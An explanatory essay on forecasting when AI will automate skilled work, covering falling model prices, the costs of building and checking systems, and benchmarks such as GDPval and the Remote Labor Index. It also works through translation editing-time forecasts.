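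In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) shows that the measured fall in model prices depends heavily on whether the measure accounts for quality. When Zhu tracked each model's own price from month to month, prices fell only about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead released better ones at similar prices. Zhu then estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and found that the price of a given capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

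Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the central estimate to about 29 percent a year. Zhu concludes that the rate describes the months studied and does not support forecasts of later ones.

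Other researchers track the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and find much faster declines. Epoch AI found that the token price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across its other milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *The Price of Progress*, which tracks the price of running the whole benchmark, gives the fivefold to tenfold range used in the worked example.

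Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counts the tokens each model uses as well as their price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite a science test on which a certain score cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched it for 0.04 cents, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. That is a 725-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

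The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost falls about 66 percent a quarter when models first reach a level and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Those rates equal a yearly fall of about 75-fold at first and less than fivefold later. One possible reason, not tested in the report, is that the first sellers of a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and won't continue once competitors have caught up.

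A falling token price doesn't make a task cheaper if the model uses proportionally more tokens. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs $1. A year later the price is $2 per million, but the best model reasons at greater length and uses 500,000 tokens, so the task still costs $1. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, and that recent training methods make new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls.

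Zhu found no clear trend for completed tasks. Two versions of the index rose and one fell, and all the intervals included zero. In November, Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an August version of the paper. The data were too weak for this purpose. They contained only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

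The next table applies each rate to the task that starts at ten times the wage.

| Price series | Yearly fall | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level on science questions, per token (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 0.6 |
| Fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 0.9 |
| Fixed benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5-fold to 10-fold | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Median token price (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | About 4-fold | 1.7 |
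| Token price at constant capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 4.5 |
| Token price of existing models (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 33 |
| Completed task (Zhu) | None established | No date |

A forecaster should use the cost per completed task, measured on the task being forecast and at a quality the employer would accept. Employers pay for finished work, however many tokens it takes. If nobody has tracked that cost over time, the best substitute for work that AI has been able to do for a while is the decline in the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, though it probably gives too early a date. Pplware relays the report's warnings that developers may train models for the tests, that good scores are not the same as useful work, and that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

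For tasks at the edge of what AI can do, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research included cost in the time horizon. It measured the length of the longest tasks that models are more likely than not to complete for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. This cost-limited horizon grew about as fast as the ordinary one. The long tasks that models complete may be unusually cheap, as Redwood acknowledges, so the remaining tasks could cost much more.

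### Building the system

A firm that automates a task with its own system also pays to build, fit and maintain it. Svanberg and colleagues modelled these costs for 414 visual tasks in American businesses outside farming. They assumed a system that matches the worker's accuracy and lasts five years. Building it costs $1,765,000 and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year, before any spending on training images or computing. At their discount rate of 5 percent, the engineering alone costs about $2.9 million over those five years, so the system has to replace labor worth about $630,000 a year. In their bakery example, the time five bakers spend checking ingredients is worth only about $14,000 a year.

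Running the system costs very little by comparison. The model assumes about 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work replaced, which the researchers consider an upper bound. A thousandfold fall in the price of computing would therefore barely reduce the bakery's total cost.

The share of vision-task pay that is worth automating depends much more on the system's scale than on most other assumptions.

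| Assumptions | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker it replaces | 30% |
| The most favorable change to any single cost | 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

Svanberg and colleagues then model the total cost of a system falling by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year from 2022. At 50 percent, machines have the cost advantage in half of the vision tasks by 2026. At 10 percent, the share is still below half in 2042. Four years of halving cuts the cost 16-fold but only about doubles the share, because many of the remaining tasks take up little of anyone's time or occur in small firms. At 20 percent a year, the same fall in cost takes about 12 years. Brookings describes the result as an early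 burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower phase that depends on much cheaper systems or new ways of selling them.

A forecaster shouldn't assume that the cost of a whole system falls as fast as the cost of its chips. Svanberg and colleagues took a 22 percent yearly fall in computing costs from earlier work on GPUs, but they expected the costs of data and engineering to fall less predictably. As computing becomes a smaller share of the total cost, its price has less effect and the total falls more slowly.

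The engineering costs in this model come from a single case study of a different kind of project, so 23 percent is a rough estimate. General models that firms can rent and use without further training would avoid much of the expense and move the result toward the lower rows of the table. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would replace custom systems entirely. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and they thought the developer of a general model was unlikely to have the data to label every firm's products.

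### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

Someone usually has to check what a machine produces. If checking costs v per task and doing the task by hand costs H, the machine's own cost has to fall to H − v instead of H. For example, take a task that costs $100 by hand and $1,000 by machine, with the machine's cost falling tenfold each year. Without checking, the machine matches the cost by hand in one year. With $60 of checking, the machine's own cost has to fall to $40, which takes 1.4 years. If checking costs $100, the combined cost of the machine and checking never falls to the cost by hand.

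Failures raise the bar further. Let p be the chance that the machine succeeds and m its cost per attempt, and suppose a person redoes every failed task. The average cost is m + v + (1 − p)H, which is below H only if

m + v < pH

With checking at $30, a machine that succeeds 80 percent of the time must cost less than $50 per attempt to save money. One that succeeds half the time, as a model does at its 50 percent time horizon, must cost less than $20. If checking costs $50, even a free machine that fails half the time saves nothing. A model whose time horizon on METR's chart matches a task's length can therefore still be far from cost parity on that task.

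Mistakes that the checker misses can cost more than the work itself. If one result in 50 contains an error that costs $5,000 to fix, errors add an average of $100 per task, as much as it costs to do the task by hand.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating work as falling exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time limits how far the cost of checking that work can fall. They argue that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. They also expect some firms to skip checks that cost too much. Such a firm would reach parity in its own accounts, while other people would bear part of the cost of its errors.

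The theory doesn't measure checking costs, which vary widely. Running a test suite on new code takes almost none of a programmer's time, but a second opinion on a medical scan may take as long as the first. AI could do some of the checking, though Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems may share blind spots and create false confidence. If a person has to spend a quarter of the original working time checking each result, automation can cut the task's cost by at most 75 percent, however cheap computing becomes.

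## What the trends show about skilled occupations

A task that is cheap to automate and check is only one part of a job. Forecasting when an occupation will be automated requires a trend measured on the work its members do. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI systems on such work, and their results look hard to reconcile. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 percent of the tasks in one test and on 6 percent of the projects in another.

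### Office tasks judged by experts

The 85 percent comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen for having the largest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that must meet World Health Organization standards.

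For the main results, other professionals compare a model's unlabeled work with an expert's on 220 of the tasks and either pick the better version or call a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, and two professionals agree only 71 percent of the time.

GPT-4o won or tied 13.7 percent of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. About 15 months after GPT-4o's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first study, reached 47.6 percent. The top score was 74 percent by February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

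Patwardhan and colleagues describe the rise among OpenAI's models as roughly linear, but a percentage can't rise in a straight line for long. Extending the line from GPT-4o through Opus 4.1 would have taken the score past 100 percent in the second half of 2027, and the actual scores were above that line.

A score of 100 percent would mean that judges never preferred the expert's version. Some of the model's work could still be unusable, because it can beat a poor piece of human work by being only slightly better. A second expert would presumably score only a little over 50 percent, since ties count toward the score. A model can therefore pass the level of a typical expert long before the curve flattens.

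The series is also becoming harder to extend. OpenAI now uses an internal second version of GDPval with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Because the test changed, that gain can't be added to scores on the original version. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of GDPval, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. GPT-6 Astra may have rated lower because it took fewer turns per task, 24 against Sol's 45.

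GDPval also gives the model everything it needs in the prompt and attached files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares it with APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work in which the relevant documents sit among unrelated ones. APEX-Agents tasks take people about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval tasks, yet the top score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30 percent. It is unclear how much the unrelated documents lowered that score, because the benchmark's developers also revised tasks to make them harder for models and scored the work against a checklist.

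A newer test supports the same conclusion. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave models a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12 percent of the work across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Because the assignments were very hard, the scores provide little evidence about how well models would do an accountant's routine work, but they show that a model can score high on GDPval and still be far from able to handle a whole deal.

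### Freelance projects

GPT-5.5's 6 percent comes from the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) obtained 240 finished projects for the index, mostly by buying them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations and music. They took people 28.9 hours on average and cost a median of $200.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. They agree 94 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best agent in October 2025, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent.

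The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's rate first appeared as 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had scored only 218 of the model's projects when the US government restricted access to it. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

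The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent represents an increase from six projects to 38. Sampling error alone gives 95 percent ranges of roughly 1 to 5 percent for the first score and 12 to 21 percent for the second. The increase is therefore real, but its size is uncertain, and the rate could have grown threefold or tenfold.

The newest agents also had more time, money and tools than the first. The first had one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newest had up to 24 hours, professional software, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and a second agent that criticised drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and better software when it scored just under 4 percent, so these can't account for the whole rise.

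A forecaster who ignores all this could treat the two scores as eight months apart and draw three curves through them. In the table, month 0 is the month of the 15.8 percent result.

| Curve | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 7 | 16 | 25 |
| Straight line | 21 | 45 | 50 |

The exponential curve passes 100 percent a day or two after reaching 99, so it is the wrong curve near the top. The other two curves reach 90 percent more than two years apart. Both also assume that the unsolved projects will be solved as readily as the earlier ones, but the early successes were mostly audio editing, images, reports and code for charts, which AI models were already good at.

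Replacing the human judges with an AI judge would make the trend less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, which had passed 3.3 percent of the time. The AI judge passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's work, while human judges passed 8.3 percent. A forecaster using the AI judge's scores would have seen the pass rate grow almost sixfold, when it had grown two and a half times. One reason is that an AI judge struggles with the same software as the AI worker. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive bathroom picture it submitted, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the 3D model was crude.

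Models are no less likely to succeed on these projects when the work takes humans longer. They still fail at transcribing music, which some professionals do quickly, but may finish hours' worth of human coding in minutes. Forecasters therefore can't use METR's time horizons to predict when models will be able to do this kind of work, whatever curve they fit.

### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

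The broadest evidence comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies computing and the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to estimate which tasks listed in O\*NET a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent. GPT-4 selected 63 percent of the tasks. The group has tested 6,648 of these so far, using written examples that contain all the information the model needs.

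People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from 41 models on a scale of 1 to 9. They were not told that a machine had written the answers. A 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits, an 8 means that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means that it is better. Across 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

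A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered AI's success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in METR's tests. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI improves across many tasks at once rather than suddenly mastering everything up to a certain length. They suspect the difference comes from METR's focus on software tasks with definite right answers.

To measure the pace, they fit this curve to the best models of each period:

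ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + δR + β log₁₀ T

Here p is the share of answers that need no edits, R is the model's release date, T is the time the task takes a person, and β is about −0.27. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every year, so the success rate follows an S-curve.

On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to 2.33, or about 42 percent a year. At that pace, the odds would reach about 11 after another four and a half years, a success rate of 92 percent. Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on task length, and 85 to 96 percent at an average worker's quality. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving as fast as before.

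The same data imply that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds far more dramatic. The doubling time is this short because the slope is gentle: success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. With METR's slope, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at −1.08, the same gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They rightly prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

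The results by occupation are also not a ranking of jobs at risk. The success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent, and lowest in law, at 50 percent, but the repair figure covers only the written part of the job.

### Translation as a worked example

Translation is mostly digital, its output is text, and it has its own long data series. In 2022 the Rome company Translated announced that it had measured the speed of progress toward a "singularity", meaning the point at which AI equals human intelligence, not the point at which a formula reaches infinity. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters* explains that the series tracks "time to edit", the average time per word that professional translators spend correcting a machine's draft during routine work.

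The time professional translators take to correct machine translation fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and at that rate would reach 1 second in around five years (The Next Web, 2023). Translated (2022) set the threshold for matching human translation at the point where top translators take no longer to correct a machine's translation than a person's.

The 2028 date follows if the time needed to check a text falls in a straight line. It fell by 1.5 seconds in about eight years, or 0.19 seconds a year, so falling from 2 seconds to 1 would take a little over five years. But a constant fall in seconds is a growing percentage fall, from 5 percent a year at the start to 9 percent at 2 seconds. If the time fell by a constant percentage instead, it would reach 1 second around 2033. The straight line would reach zero by then, which is impossible because checking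 a text requires reading it.

At the threshold of 1 second per word, a person still spends 50 minutes correcting a 3,000-word document, compared with 100 minutes at 2 seconds per word, so reaching the threshold would not mean that translators had been automated. The forecast is about how fast a translator can work with a machine and doesn't cover how many translators clients will want.

Translated had an interest in both answers because it sells both professional and machine translation. It also controlled the data. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* describes the sample as the 136,000 highest-performing freelancers on Matecat, the company's own editing tool. A shift toward easier texts or language pairs would shorten editing time even if the software did not improve.

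The company, Translated, expected requests for professional translation to grow about tenfold and demand for machine translation to grow at least a hundredfold. Translators' total editing hours depend on demand as well as editing speed. Halving the time editing takes would raise total hours fivefold if demand grew tenfold, but cut them by 60 percent if demand fell by a fifth.

The limited evidence since then looks more like the second case, though the 2028 date is still ahead. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count by the data firm Vollna of over 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025, in which postings fell 20 percent for translation, 32 percent for writing, and 27 percent for IT and networking. Upwork's managers blamed AI for weakness in contracts of $500 or less. The count covers one platform, in a year when most of its categories shrank, and it misses translators who work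 for agencies or regular clients. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, adds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, so some demand is moving rather than disappearing.

An experiment gives a better idea of how much stronger models help translators. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with either one of 13 language models or no model. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made translators 12.3 percent faster, raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent, and improved their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

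At that rate, doubling a translator's speed takes about six tenfold increases in training compute, or a millionfold rise. With the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues used for hardware and spending, compute grows tenfold about every 21 months, so the doubling would take about ten years, a gain of 6 or 7 percent a year. The newer models also had better algorithms, which may account for some of the improvement attributed to compute.

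Merali found gains four times larger for less skilled translators than for more skilled ones. A model could therefore reduce the pay premium for skill well before it reduces the number of jobs. A later experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), examines the same question in consulting, data analysis and management.

### From faster tasks to finished output

In software, a large gain on individual tasks can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

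A simple formula shows how both figures can be true. If a team spends a share c of its time on coding and AI makes coding s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, its output grows by a factor of

1/(1 − c + c/s)

A rise of 180 percent makes s 2.8, which increases output by 30 percent if coding takes up about 36 percent of the team's time. Real projects are messier than the formula. With c at 36 percent, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56 percent. A hyperbola fitted to coding speed could therefore reach its singularity while the number of releases less than doubled.

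OpenAI has similar data on its own researchers. In October 2026, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents also worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Yet OpenAI doesn't take the increase in measurable activity as proof of faster science, and its specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise in success rates.

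### Between a rising score and an automated job

Reliability is the gap that a curve comes closest to measuring. Suppose models do reach 92 percent on the MIT tasks, and a worker's week contains ten such tasks that all have to be right. If errors are independent, a model would complete all ten correctly 43 percent of the time. At 99 percent per task, it would do so 90 percent of the time. On the MIT curve, going from 92 to 99 percent takes longer than the whole rise from 60 to 92 percent, because progress slows near the top. Mertens and colleagues forecast near-perfect success, at an average worker's quality, around 2035.

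None of the main tests covers coordination with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that require conversation, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need teamwork or contact with the client. Brand and Burnham note that all these tests start from one fixed request, while people at work go back and forth to find out what someone wants.

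Other work is missing from the data. The MIT screening removed 37 percent of O\*NET's tasks, many of them physical, and a fitted curve can't measure progress on tasks that nobody has tested. Where the law requires a licensed person to examine a patient or sign a document, better software doesn't change who has to do it.

These remaining tasks determine whether the job survives. If machines take over nine-tenths of an accountant's hours, the remaining tenth still needs an accountant, although one accountant might now serve ten times as many clients. Whether that means fewer accountants depends on how much the number of clients grows. OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven within one occupation, with a success rate of 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the software that serves models to users, so a forecast based on the average would give the wrong automation date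 for both tasks.

Firms also have to adopt the system. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) points out that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. Mertens and colleagues add that their tests give the model information that a real firm might find costly, or even illegal, to supply.

### Why the gaps could close together

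The gaps listed here may not be separate obstacles, each with its own timetable. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that a system general enough to do all of today's remote work would probably have the skills to learn new work too.

Some evidence suggests shared causes. Many failures on the Remote Labor Index came from agents that couldn't check their own work. An agent that operated ordinary software well would make fewer such mistakes, and it could also search a company's files and judge other agents' output. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to inspect its documents before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points. In the MIT data, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families.

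Forecasters have also underestimated progress on tests more than once, as Cotra did for METR's time horizon and Ge and colleagues did with their sigmoid. A forecaster who treats today's 15.8 percent on freelance projects as a lasting limit could easily make the same mistake.

This is a good argument against expecting long delays in automating digital work when people can quickly judge the result. It is weaker for jobs with physical or licensed parts, and forecasters who underestimate a score haven't necessarily underestimated how fast employers reorganise. A cautious forecaster would allow for the possibility that several digital occupations change within a few years of each other, but wouldn't take the date from a single curve.

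The next table sorts the questions people bring to these curves.

| Question | Use of a fitted curve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How fast have scores on this test risen? | Can answer | Needs the same tasks, judges and working conditions throughout |
| When will models reach 90 percent on it? | Can bound | The freelance scores give 8 to 45 months, depending on the curve |
| When could AI do this kind of task unaided? | Can bound | Gives an early date if the pace holds, because the tests supply the context |
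| When will the hardest task in the job fall? | Cannot address | The series may contain nothing like it |
| When will employers hand over the work? | Cannot address | Depends on cost, law and reorganisation |
| How many people will the occupation employ? | Cannot address | Depends on demand as well as speed |
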